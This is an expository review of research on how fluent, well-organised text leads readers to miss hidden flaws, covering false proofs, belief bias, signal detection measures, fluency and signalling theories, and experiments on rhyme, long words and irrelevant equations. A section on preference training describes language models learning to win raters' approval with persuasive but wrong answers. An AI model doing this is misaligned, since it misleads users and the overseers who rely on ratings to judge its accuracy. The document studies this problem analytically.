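# Fluent but Empty: How Readers Are Misled by Well-Structured Machine-Written Text, and How They Find Hidden Flaws in Reasoning

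## A false proof and the terms needed to study it

Readers respond to a text's form (its wording, organisation, tone and layout) as well as to its substance, meaning its true, relevant and supported content. A well-made text can have weak content, and psychologists and mathematics educators have long studied how readers cope with such texts. The subject has become more pressing since large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to produce clear, orderly prose whether or not the content is sound. But the difficulty is older than these programs, and a piece of school algebra shows it well.

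The algebra appears to prove that 2 = 1. It starts from two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero.

| Line | As written | How the line follows | With a in place of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b | assumption | a = a, true |
| 2 | a² = ab | multiply both sides by a | a² = a², true |
| 3 | a² − b² = ab − b² | subtract b² from both sides | 0 = 0, true |
| 4 | (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) | factor both sides | 0 × 2a = a × 0, true |
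| 5 | a + b = b | divide both sides by a − b | 2a = a, false |
| 6 | 2b = b | replace a with b | 2a = a, false |
| 7 | 2 = 1 | divide both sides by b | 2 = 1, false |

The last column follows a method from The Math Doctors, a site that answers questions about mathematics. The method is to substitute the first line's a = b into each later line and find the last line that is still true. Here that is line four, because line five divides both sides by a − b, which is zero, and division by zero is undefined. With a = b, line four reduces to 0 = 0, as does 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, where crossing out the zeros would also "prove" that 2 = 1.

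On the page, though, line five looks like ordinary cancellation. The same bracket stands on both sides, students learn early to strike out a common factor, and there is no visible zero. One correspondent of The Math Doctors copied out the whole proof and wrote the name of a textbook rule beside each step. Beside line five he put the "Division Property of Equality", which is the right name. In full, the rule allows the division only when the divisor is not zero, and he had left the condition out. (The opening condition matters too. Su, in *One Equals Zero!*, begins a version of the proof with two non-zero numbers; if a and b were both zero, lines five and six would happen to be true and the first false line would be the seventh.)

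Readers know that something is wrong here because they know that 2 is not 1. In 1997 a pupil told The Math Doctors that a geometry teacher had called the proof mathematically sound, though neither of them could see how 2 could equal 1. The Math Doctors replied that the result itself showed the method was unsound. A reader who knows the result is false only needs to find the error. NRICH, a mathematics education site, recommends faulty proofs of "obviously" wrong results as training in reading proofs. They are probably good training, but they are easier to judge than most arguments.

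A plausible conclusion doesn't alert readers to a flaw in the reasoning behind it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so someone who checks only that answer has no reason to look at the method. But crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, and the correct answer is 1/2.

Verbal arguments can mislead in the same way. All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, as swapping the terms shows: all dogs have lungs; all cats have lungs; therefore all cats are dogs. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) uses the rose argument to introduce belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. It also reprints acceptance rates from a well-known experiment, published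 by Evans and colleagues in 1983, in which participants judged whether short arguments were logically valid. They accepted invalid arguments 92% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 8% of the time when it was not.

### Empty, false and flawed

A hidden flaw, as in line five, is an error that breaks an argument but leaves its surface looking normal. It is easy to run together with two other failings. Suppose a manager must decide whether to pay for mentors for new staff, and receives this (invented) advice:

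> Retaining talent calls for a holistic approach that puts people first. By aligning mentoring with the evolving needs of our teams, we can build a resilient culture in which everyone is equipped to thrive.

Nothing in it is clearly false, but the manager learns nothing from it about whether mentors keep people in their jobs, what they cost, or who should get one. This is empty writing, text whose form suggests substance that is not there. Emptiness is hard to measure partly because a fact-checker would have nothing to correct, though researchers have begun trying to measure it in machine-written text.

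Now suppose the advice includes the claim that 40% of new staff left within six months, when the figure in the payroll records is 15%. This is a plain false statement, which the manager can check against the records without following any argument.

The third version of the advice reads: "New staff who asked for a mentor stayed longer than those who did not, so giving everyone a mentor will reduce departures." The first half may be accurate, and the conclusion is plausible and may even be true. But people who ask for a mentor may already have meant to stay, and the advice gives no reason to think otherwise. A manager who checked every figure could still miss this flaw, because it is a missing premise. To find it, the reader needs to question the warrant, the often unstated reason that allows the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

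All of these passages are easy to read. Psychologists call the reader's sense of this ease fluency, and here it doesn't help the manager tell one failing from another. A document can have several of these failings at once, but it still matters which of them an experimenter has planted, because catching a wrong percentage takes a different skill from doubting the mentor argument, and a reader may well have only one of those skills.

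### Scoring a reader

To measure how well people find flaws, researchers can give them a mix of flawed and sound texts and ask them to flag the flawed ones. The detection rate is the share of flawed texts that a reader flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound texts that the reader flags. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a reader who flags every text has a detection rate of 100%.

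Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the senses, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so 50% becomes 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly −1. A reader who flags flawed and sound texts equally often, as someone guessing would, has a d′ of zero. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for COVID-19 headlines in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, but count how often people believe true and false headlines instead of how often they flag them.

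If reader A flags 70% of the flawed texts and 30% of the sound ones, the z values are 0.52 and −0.52, and d′ is about 1.05. If reader B flags 50% and 10%, the z values are 0 and −1.28, and d′ is about 1.28. B misses more flaws than A but is better at telling flawed texts from sound ones.

That result rests on a model in which every text arouses some suspicion, flawed texts arouse more on average, and the reader flags any text that passes a personal threshold. The degrees of suspicion form two overlapping bell curves, one for flawed texts and one for sound texts, and d′ is the distance between their centres. The model predicts a difference between the two readers even though subtracting false alarm rate from hit rate gives both 40 points, and both would be right 70% of the time on an equal mixture of texts. B has the higher threshold. If B lowered it until the false alarm rate reached A's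 30%, B would catch about 78% of the flawed texts, against A's 70%.

The ranking therefore depends on the model, which assumes that the two curves are equally wide. Trippas and colleagues tested that assumption on 22 studies of logical arguments, with 993 participants, and found that it held well except in one study where nearly everyone scored very high. Perfect scores also cause a practical problem, because the z of 100% is infinite. Puebla and colleagues avoid this by moving extreme scores slightly toward the middle, so a reader who catches ten out of ten flaws counts as having caught 95%.

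A study that uses only flawed texts can't distinguish skill at finding flaws from a tendency to object. If a training course raises the detection rate from 50% to 70%, the students may have learned to see flaws or only to object more often. The false alarm rate, which is how often they object to sound texts, would show which, but a study without sound texts can't measure it.

Something similar happened with the Bad News Game, an online game that shows players weakened examples of the techniques used to spread misinformation. In 2020 Basol and colleagues reported that playing it lowered belief in false tweets, and concluded that players had become better at spotting such techniques. Their participants rated 18 false tweets and only three true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, ran four replications with 24 false and eight true tweets and 353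 participants in all. Belief in the false tweets fell again, by 0.58 on a standardised scale, but belief in the true tweets also fell, by 0.51. The players had become more suspicious, and the researchers found no gain in their ability to tell true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, had reached the same conclusion by reanalysing earlier experiments.

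Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments on games and videos of this sort, with 37,025 participants, and found better discrimination and no general rise in suspicion. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, helped to develop the game. Researchers still disagree about whether the training works, but both sides now score the true items as well as the false ones.

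The same arithmetic can be applied to the 1983 experiment by counting each "invalid" verdict as a flag. When the conclusion was believable, participants flagged 8% of the invalid arguments and 8% of the valid ones, so d′ was zero. When it was unbelievable, they flagged 92% of the invalid arguments but also 54% of the valid ones, and d′ was about 1.3. Across their 22 studies, however, Trippas and colleagues found almost the same sensitivity for believable and unbelievable conclusions, although individuals differed in how far their beliefs swayed them. This fits an earlier proposal by Dube and colleagues that a believable conclusion mainly makes people readier to accept an argument, good or bad, rather than making them stop reasoning, as the 1983 figures seem to suggest. Even so, a reader who reasons as well as usual but is less suspicious will miss more flaws in a report with a sensible-looking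 conclusion.

### How a language model learns to write

A language model learns to write in stages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that the model first processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicting each token from the ones before it and adjusting its internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. To write, it repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the text. No step looks up whether a claim is true. A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplied George W. Bush, and then continued with scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers next train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then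 use preference training to teach it to produce answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model until its answers earn higher predicted scores. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style and calls the reward "at best a proxy" for what developers want. Many developers now also add training that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics, but most prose cannot be checked this way.

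Preference training can therefore favour substance only as far as the raters, or the models that imitate them, can recognise it, and raters are readers like any others. To test whether good form makes readers believe weak content, an experimenter has to change the form and keep the content the same. A study of how people find or miss hidden flaws needs to include sound texts among the flawed ones. It should preferably also ask readers to point to the error, since they may flag the right text for the wrong reason. Because people also write fluent nonsense, testing whether the problem is worse when a machine wrote the text takes more than a collection of bad chatbot answers. It requires human and machine texts on the same subjects, with flaws that are similarly hard to find.

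## Why good form might stand in for good content: the theory

Nobody can check everything they read, so readers judge content partly by outward signs, and the easiest sign to see is how the text is written. Theories disagree about whether relying on it is a mistake.

### Ease taken for truth

According to the theory of processing fluency, readers treat the ease of reading a sentence as evidence that it is true, without knowing where that ease comes from. Repetition, sharp print, rhyme and a coherent passage can all produce it. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, report that people seem unable to tell these sources apart. The ease of reading skilled writing may therefore feel the same as the ease of reading a claim one has seen many times.

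This sounds like a plain error, but Reber and Unkelbach argue that the habit is often reasonable. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how likely a fluent statement is to be true:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has seen before, and assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The formula then reduces to P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has seen. If that share is above half, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false, so believing it is more likely to be correct than guessing at random.

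This result is weaker than it may seem. On this assumption, fluency does not help separate true statements from false ones, and someone who ignored it and believed everything would do just as well. Fluency is evidence of truth only if true statements are easier to process on average. Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect this. A fact has one true version and endless false ones (their example is the height of the Great Pyramid), so people should hear the true version more often than any single false one. True statements also fit together, which makes them easier to read. Both reasons are plausible, though Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has direct evidence on how often the statements people meet in daily life are true.

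Neither reason applies when a text is easy to read only because it is well written. A language model can state a wrong height for the pyramid as fluently as the right one, and surround it with details consistent with the error.

Readers may be able to learn whether ease of reading goes with truth or falsehood. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants first saw obviously true and obviously false statements, some in easy-to-read colours and some in hard-to-read ones. When the easy-to-read statements had all been false, participants later judged difficult statements true more often than easy ones. This reversal held even when the later ease came from repetition rather than colour. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports this "ecological" version of the theory, in which ease has no fixed meaning and people learn from their surroundings what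 it signals.

### Polish as a costly signal

Economists would explain trust in polished writing by the effort it takes to produce, rather than by how easy it feels to read. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that an act can be informative because it is hard to do, provided that it is easier for people who have the quality in question. Suppose that being believed is worth ten hours of work to an author. An author who understands the subject can write it up well in four hours, while one who doesn't would need fifteen. Only the first will bother, so readers can infer understanding from polish, which economists call a separating equilibrium. If a chatbot cuts both times to a few minutes, both authors will polish their work and readers can infer very little from it, which is a pooling equilibrium.

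The change need not be so complete to do damage. Take 100 sound texts and 100 unsound ones, with invented rates of polish:

| | Sound texts with polish | Unsound texts with polish | Chance that a polished text is sound | Chance that a rough text is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish is costly | 80 | 20 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Polish is cheap | 95 | 90 | 95/185 = 0.51 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

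Sound texts are better presented than before, which is a gain. But a reader who still gives a polished text an 80% chance of being sound now overestimates that chance by 29 percentage points. A rough text is still less likely to be sound, but only 15 of the 200 texts are rough. If authors of weak work relied on chatbots more than other authors did, polish could become a sign of weak work. This possibility comes up again with scientific preprints.

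*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes the same loss in science and calls it "polished mediocrity." It argues that reviewers could once infer something about the effort behind a study from a rough draft, and that they lose this hint when every manuscript looks professional. The paper doesn't measure this effect; the best measurements come from hiring.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for a job with a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post. Before chatbots were common, a one standard deviation increase in tailoring helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Bids ran from $30 to $250. Better-tailored proposals also took more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After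 chatbots spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success among the workers they hired.

Employers, then, stopped paying for a signal that no longer worked. Workers bore the loss, especially the more able ones. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the earlier market without written signals, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers came out about even because they also paid lower wages. The study looked at tailoring, which is not quite the same as polish, and at workers' ability rather than the truth of a text, but the mechanism is the one in the table.

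### Trust by default, or constant watch

Both accounts assume that the reader is judging the text at all. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks that people mostly aren't. According to his truth-default theory, people passively believe what others tell them and don't consider the possibility of deception until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a researcher's question.

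Levine's best argument is that believing by default is useful. *When to believe lies* asks readers to imagine a world where everyone had to assess every piece of incoming information. Most people are honest most of the time, so someone who believes by default is usually right and avoids all that work. Suspicion also seems to help little. Across hundreds of experiments, people who had to sort truths from lies were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that suspicion makes people better at catching lies but worse at recognising truths, and the gains and losses average out. In signal detection terms, suspicion shifts the threshold but does little to improve sensitivity.

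People are worse at detecting deception when nothing triggers their suspicion. Psychologists often use confederates, research assistants who pose as ordinary participants. By Levine's account, the real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy in detecting this deception is close to zero rather than 54%.

Most of the experiments gave participants little to judge by except the speaker's manner, which is a poor guide, so he doesn't conclude that people can't detect lies. People do much better when they can compare what a speaker said with known facts, ask about motives or check the claims. A text's polish is roughly like a speaker's manner, so the theory suggests that suspicion will help readers very little if they still judge a text by its form.

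Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, deny that belief is the default. Speakers and listeners rarely have exactly the same interests, so if listeners trusted blindly, speakers could mislead them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people do go on listening, they must be able to adjust their trust fairly well. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people move confidently among strangers but also watch, mostly without noticing, for anyone about to bump into them. They also ask how people who examine claims only when circumstances call for it could recognise those circumstances without already being on watch.

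In their view, people check both the content and whether its source is competent and honest. Checking the content can take little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, and people notice contradictions as they do so. For example, someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will notice the conflict without deliberately checking, because medical training takes years.

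Researchers also dispute the evidence. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught people supposed Hopi words with sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true, as though belief came first and rejection took extra work. Sperber and colleagues object that learning such a sentence is false has no consequences for anyone, so participants had no reason to be careful. When Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic belief.

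*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (1.12 standard deviations), and were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones. Gullible readers would not produce this pattern. But these participants were rating accuracy because researchers had asked them to, and in Levine's theory the request itself triggers suspicion. Nearly every experiment that asks readers to find flaws has the same problem, so participants may do much better in them than they would when reading an ordinary report.

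Despite their dispute, the two theories lead to similar expectations about hidden flaws. A proof that 2 = 1 contradicts something every reader knows, so it both provides a trigger and fails a coherence check. The argument about mentors provides no trigger and passes the check, because the missing premise isn't on the page to contradict anything. Levine and Sperber would both have reason to expect the manager to overlook the missing premise.

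### Training for approval

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that human testimony is reliable largely because audiences are watchful. Audiences influence a language model more directly, because in preference training developers adjust the model towards answers that raters score highly. These can include answers that only look right.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers want correct answers, but for most prose they can only measure how often raters accept answers as correct. Before training, acceptance and correctness may correlate quite well. Training then raises acceptance by any available means, including some that don't make answers more correct.

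Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters accept 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so rated correctness is 60%. Training then makes the model more persuasive but no more knowledgeable, though nobody intends to deceive anyone. Raters still accept 45 of the right answers, but they now accept 35 of the wrong ones. Rated correctness rises to 80%, while actual correctness stays at 50%. Before training, an accepted answer had a 75% chance of being right (45 out of 60). Afterwards, the chance is 56% (45 out of 80).

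Raters do prefer correct answers, other things being equal, so training on their preferences can also raise correctness. A gap between how correct answers look and how correct they are opens only if raters miss some errors and the model can more easily learn to look right than to be right. The gap should therefore be small for questions that raters can check quickly and larger for long or specialised answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. Its evaluators, who judged chatbot answers over three rounds, often failed to distinguish correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. They were not producing training data, however, so the study is evidence only of how such judgments go wrong. Other experiments have measured how preference training affects readers' accuracy when answers contain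 errors.

### Forty steps

Long arguments are hard to check, even for a reader with no psychological biases, because small chances of error accumulate. If an argument has 40 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About one such argument in three therefore contains an error, even though each step deserves confidence.

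Suppose exactly one of the 40 steps is bad and a reader checks ten at random. The reader has a 25% chance of finding the bad step, and would need to check 36 steps to have a 90% chance. This assumes that the reader always recognises a bad step. If the reader recognises it only half the time, checking ten steps gives a 12.5% chance of finding it.

Finding no errors is also weaker reassurance than it feels. If a reader starts from the 67% chance that all 40 steps are right, then spends perhaps an hour checking ten of them perfectly and finds no errors, the chance rises by only seven percentage points, to about 74%, because the other 30 steps still have to be right.

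Readers check the steps where something seems off, and a good instinct for weak spots saves a lot of checking. But smooth, confident prose may defeat that instinct. In the proof that 2 = 1, for example, the invalid line looks as routine as the lines around it.

Checking also takes time, and readers may do less of it as writing gets easier. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) presents an economic model in which readers check only papers by authors of middling reputation. They trust authors with the best reputations without checking and don't read those with the worst. As writing gets easier, readers check a narrower range of authors, and established names matter more. The outcome reverses if AI makes checking easier fast enough. In one illustrative case, readers check every paper by the time writing takes half as much effort as before and checking takes a quarter as much. The model doesn't establish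 which outcome is happening, but it shows that the outcome depends on the effort of checking as well as the effort of writing.

### Where the predictions differ

These accounts can all be partly right, even about the same reader. They differ most clearly on what happens once readers know that polished text takes little effort to produce.

If readers trust polish because it takes effort to produce, they should discount it once machines make it easy, as the employers on Freelancer.com discounted tailored proposals. Recruiters seem to adjust as well. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that when they learn that applicants use language models, they put more value on good letters written by people. But in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) expect readers in general to fall into a "Fluency Trap", in which they go on trusting fluent text as if it still took effort to produce.

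In the ecological version of fluency theory, whether people adjust depends on feedback. Unkelbach's participants could see that the easy statements were false, and an employer soon finds out whether the website works, but a manager who pays for mentors may never learn that the argument for them was bad. So the quick adjustment in hiring is only weak evidence that readers of reports and arguments will adjust too. Reber and Unkelbach also cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which ease affected judgments of truth most when it was unexpected, so smooth prose might sway readers less once they expect it from a chatbot.

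An experimenter could separate the effect of felt ease from that of signalled effort by giving readers an easy and a difficult version of the same text and telling them that a machine had worded both without effort. The difference in wording would then not be evidence of an author's effort. If readers still believed the easy version more, felt ease could explain the difference in belief, but signalling could not.

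Truth-default theory predicts less benefit from general knowledge, because a person may know that chatbots make things up and still not think of it while reading a particular answer. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies the theory to AI and opens with students who used references that a chatbot had invented. If he is right, readers should find far fewer flaws when nobody has asked them to look, whereas Sperber and colleagues would expect them to notice at least the errors that matter to them and clash with what they know. A third view, the adaptive lie detector account, which Levine and Street (2024) compare with truth-default theory in *Lie–truth judgments*, assumes no default. It holds that people weigh each piece of information by how informative they think it is, so those who learn that polish is not very informative should turn to something else, such as who sent the text and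 why.

The argument about training implies that such learning might not last. If raters came to distrust smooth prose and reward, say, frequent citations, preference training would produce answers with more citations, whether or not the sources supported the claims.

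## Experiments on text that reads easily, sounds learned or means nothing

To test whether form affects belief, an experimenter has to change a text's form without changing its content, for example by changing the colour of the letters. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested 229 undergraduates on 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read and some in colours that were harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

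The colour of the text has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the experiment isolates ease of reading very well. But the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations. Later experiments with coloured text have found anything from no effect to more than a full standard deviation, which suggests that something besides colour affects the results.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on work by Hansen and colleagues, which had suggested that ease of reading sways people most when it is unexpected. Participants read statements in high-contrast colours faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge those statements true, even when the contrast changed unexpectedly. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked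 less robust than researchers had thought. The result also weakens the case for expecting smooth prose to lose its influence once readers are used to it, since that expectation rested partly on Hansen and colleagues' finding about unexpected ease.

### Rhyme, repetition and effort

*The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999) tested whether rhyme makes a saying seem more accurate. The researchers took 30 little-known rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and replaced one rhyming word with a synonym to make versions like "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students rated how accurately each saying described human behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, all 60 students said no.

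The students found the rhyming and altered versions equally easy to understand. This is slight evidence against fluency theory, though rhyme might make reading easier in a way that a question about comprehension doesn't measure. At first McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested that people treat beauty as a sign of truth. In a second study, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they leaned towards fluency as the explanation. They also found that rhyme had less influence when they cautioned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

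A recent replication in Croatian supports the first finding, that rhyme raises ratings, better than the second, that a caution helps. Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, gave 153 young adults 50 uncommon proverbs, some rhyming and some not, half of them reworded. With ordinary instructions, rhyming proverbs scored 5.28 out of 7 and their reworded versions 5.04. That gap is 4% of the scale's range, against about 14% in the 1999 study. Rewording made no difference to proverbs that had never rhymed, so the loss of rhyme seems to explain the gap. Among participants told to attend only to meaning, the gap was 0.09 points rather than 0.24, but this reduction could easily be chance. The replication therefore neither confirms nor rules out that a caution helps.

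The effect of repetition has much more evidence behind it. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with suspiciously strong results. The correction was justified because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the subject reported a significant effect. But someone who reads a polished report once is not seeing a repeated statement. If the polish works like good print or a rhyme, the smaller and less certain effects found for those are a better guide to its influence.

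Besides finding a claim easy or hard to read, people may find it easy or hard to think of reasons to believe it, and some theories predict that they will treat this as evidence too. In the first of two preregistered experiments in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), 128 people listed either two or six reasons why a headline might be true, or why it might be false. A pilot group had found the six headlines, three real and three fake, neither clearly credible nor clearly not credible. Listing six reasons felt harder than listing two (a median difficulty of 8 out of 9, against 6.8) and took 33 minutes rather than 18, but it made no reliable difference to how credible people found the headlines. The second experiment, with 135 people, added a 20-second time limit and again found no effect.

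The direction of the reasons did matter. In the first experiment, people who had to argue for the headlines rated their credibility at 4.92 out of 9, and those who had to argue against them at 3.65. So the content of the reasons seems to have affected the ratings more than the difficulty of finding them. The experiments are weaker evidence against fluency theory in general, because they varied the ease of finding reasons, not the ease of reading, and even two reasons felt fairly hard to find. The researchers also chose the first experiment's sample size to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, so they would probably have missed one as small as Reber and Schwarz found.

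A change of form can also affect belief without making a message harder to process. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed people an educational video about viruses. Viewers found its message less credible when the researchers laid a ghost image over the picture, and when the video contained the small oddities of computer-generated faces and voices. Viewers did not find the video with these oddities harder to process. Perhaps the oddities made them suspicious. So if changing a text's polish changes belief, experimenters can't assume that ease of reading was the cause.

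Researchers still disagree about whether ease of processing can outweigh knowledge. In some studies, repetition swayed even people who knew the relevant fact. Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which people rely on ease first and knowledge second. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines that model and reports new experiments with 324 participants, which favoured a model in which knowledge comes first. If that is right, specialists have some protection from smooth writing within their field and very little outside it.

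### Long words

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments to test whether this works. The first row of the table shows how confident readers were that a university should admit an applicant, on a scale from −7 to 7. The other rows show how intelligent readers rated the author, on a scale from 1 to 7.

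| Readers | How the two versions differed | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | An application essay as written, or with its nouns, verbs and adjectives changed to their longest synonyms | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| 39 | Two translations of Descartes, with his name | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 39 (the same experiment) | The same translations, without his name | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 85 | A dissertation abstract with its long words shortened, or as written | 4.80 | 4.26 |
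| 51 | An essay in a plain font or one that was hard to read | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| 27 | An essay in normal print, or from a printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the experiment with the dissertation abstract, Oppenheimer swapped words as mechanically as in the first experiment, but for shorter ones, and readers rated the author as more intelligent. This answers an obvious objection to the first experiment, that readers may have disliked the clumsy sentences that mechanical swapping is likely to produce, rather than the long words.

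The faint print reversed the pattern. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could see why the page was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. If so, people can discount a feeling of difficulty when its source is obvious. Readers of machine-written prose would have to do something similar with a feeling of ease. However, an experiment with only 27 students is weak support for this conclusion.

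The other results are also weak individually. Oppenheimer describes the main effects of complexity in the first two experiments as statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce effects this large less than 5% of the time if long words made no difference. But the test values he prints correspond to about 9% and 6% on the usual two-sided test. The experiment with abstracts falls almost exactly at 5%, and the font experiment is significant only on a one-sided test. The best evidence is that all four results go in the same direction. But the participants were all Stanford students, who could probably work out what the long words meant, and Oppenheimer asked what they thought of the author rather than whether they believed the text.

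J. Scott Armstrong had found the opposite among academics. For *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), he rewrote passages from management journals to make them easier or harder to read without changing their content, and asked management professors to rate the competence of the research. They rated the harder versions higher. This study was also small, but the two results can both be right, because difficulty may hurt a writer only where readers don't expect it and may even help where they do. Professors expect research to be difficult, and they may take a plain style as a sign that the author doesn't belong to the field, a possibility Oppenheimer himself mentions.

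### Equations and brain scans

An author can also leave the prose alone and add something learned to it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 people online who said that they had a postgraduate degree. Each read two abstracts from respected journals, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of people with a criminal record, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. At the end of one abstract, Eriksson had added a sentence adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times:

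> A mathematical model (TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf) is developed to describe sequential effects.

Neither abstract mentions sequential effects, or anything that the symbols could stand for. Half the participants saw the equation in the first abstract and half in the second, so a difference in quality between the two papers could not explain the result. On average, the equation raised the rating by 4.7 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences in rating follow a bell curve, roughly 59 readers in 100 would prefer the abstract with the equation, compared with 50 by chance.

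The average hides large differences between fields:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The natural interpretation is that people who could assess the equation ignored it and the rest counted it as a merit. Eriksson notes that he did not test this, and people who choose mathematics may differ from others in more than their training. Experience of research did not help by itself. The most experienced readers, with over 100 research reports behind them, gave at least as much extra credit for the equation as readers of 10 to 100 reports did.

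In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues described psychological findings and followed each with either a good explanation or a circular one that merely restated the finding. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read only these explanations. Others read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, though this did nothing to explain the finding.

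According to Eriksson's summary, the irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts, while experts found them no better or even worse. The effect on non-experts was largest for circular explanations, which makes the study unusually relevant to hidden flaws, because a circular explanation looks like an argument but lacks the substance. Students who had taken a semester of cognitive neuroscience were still impressed, so a little knowledge of the field didn't prevent the effect.

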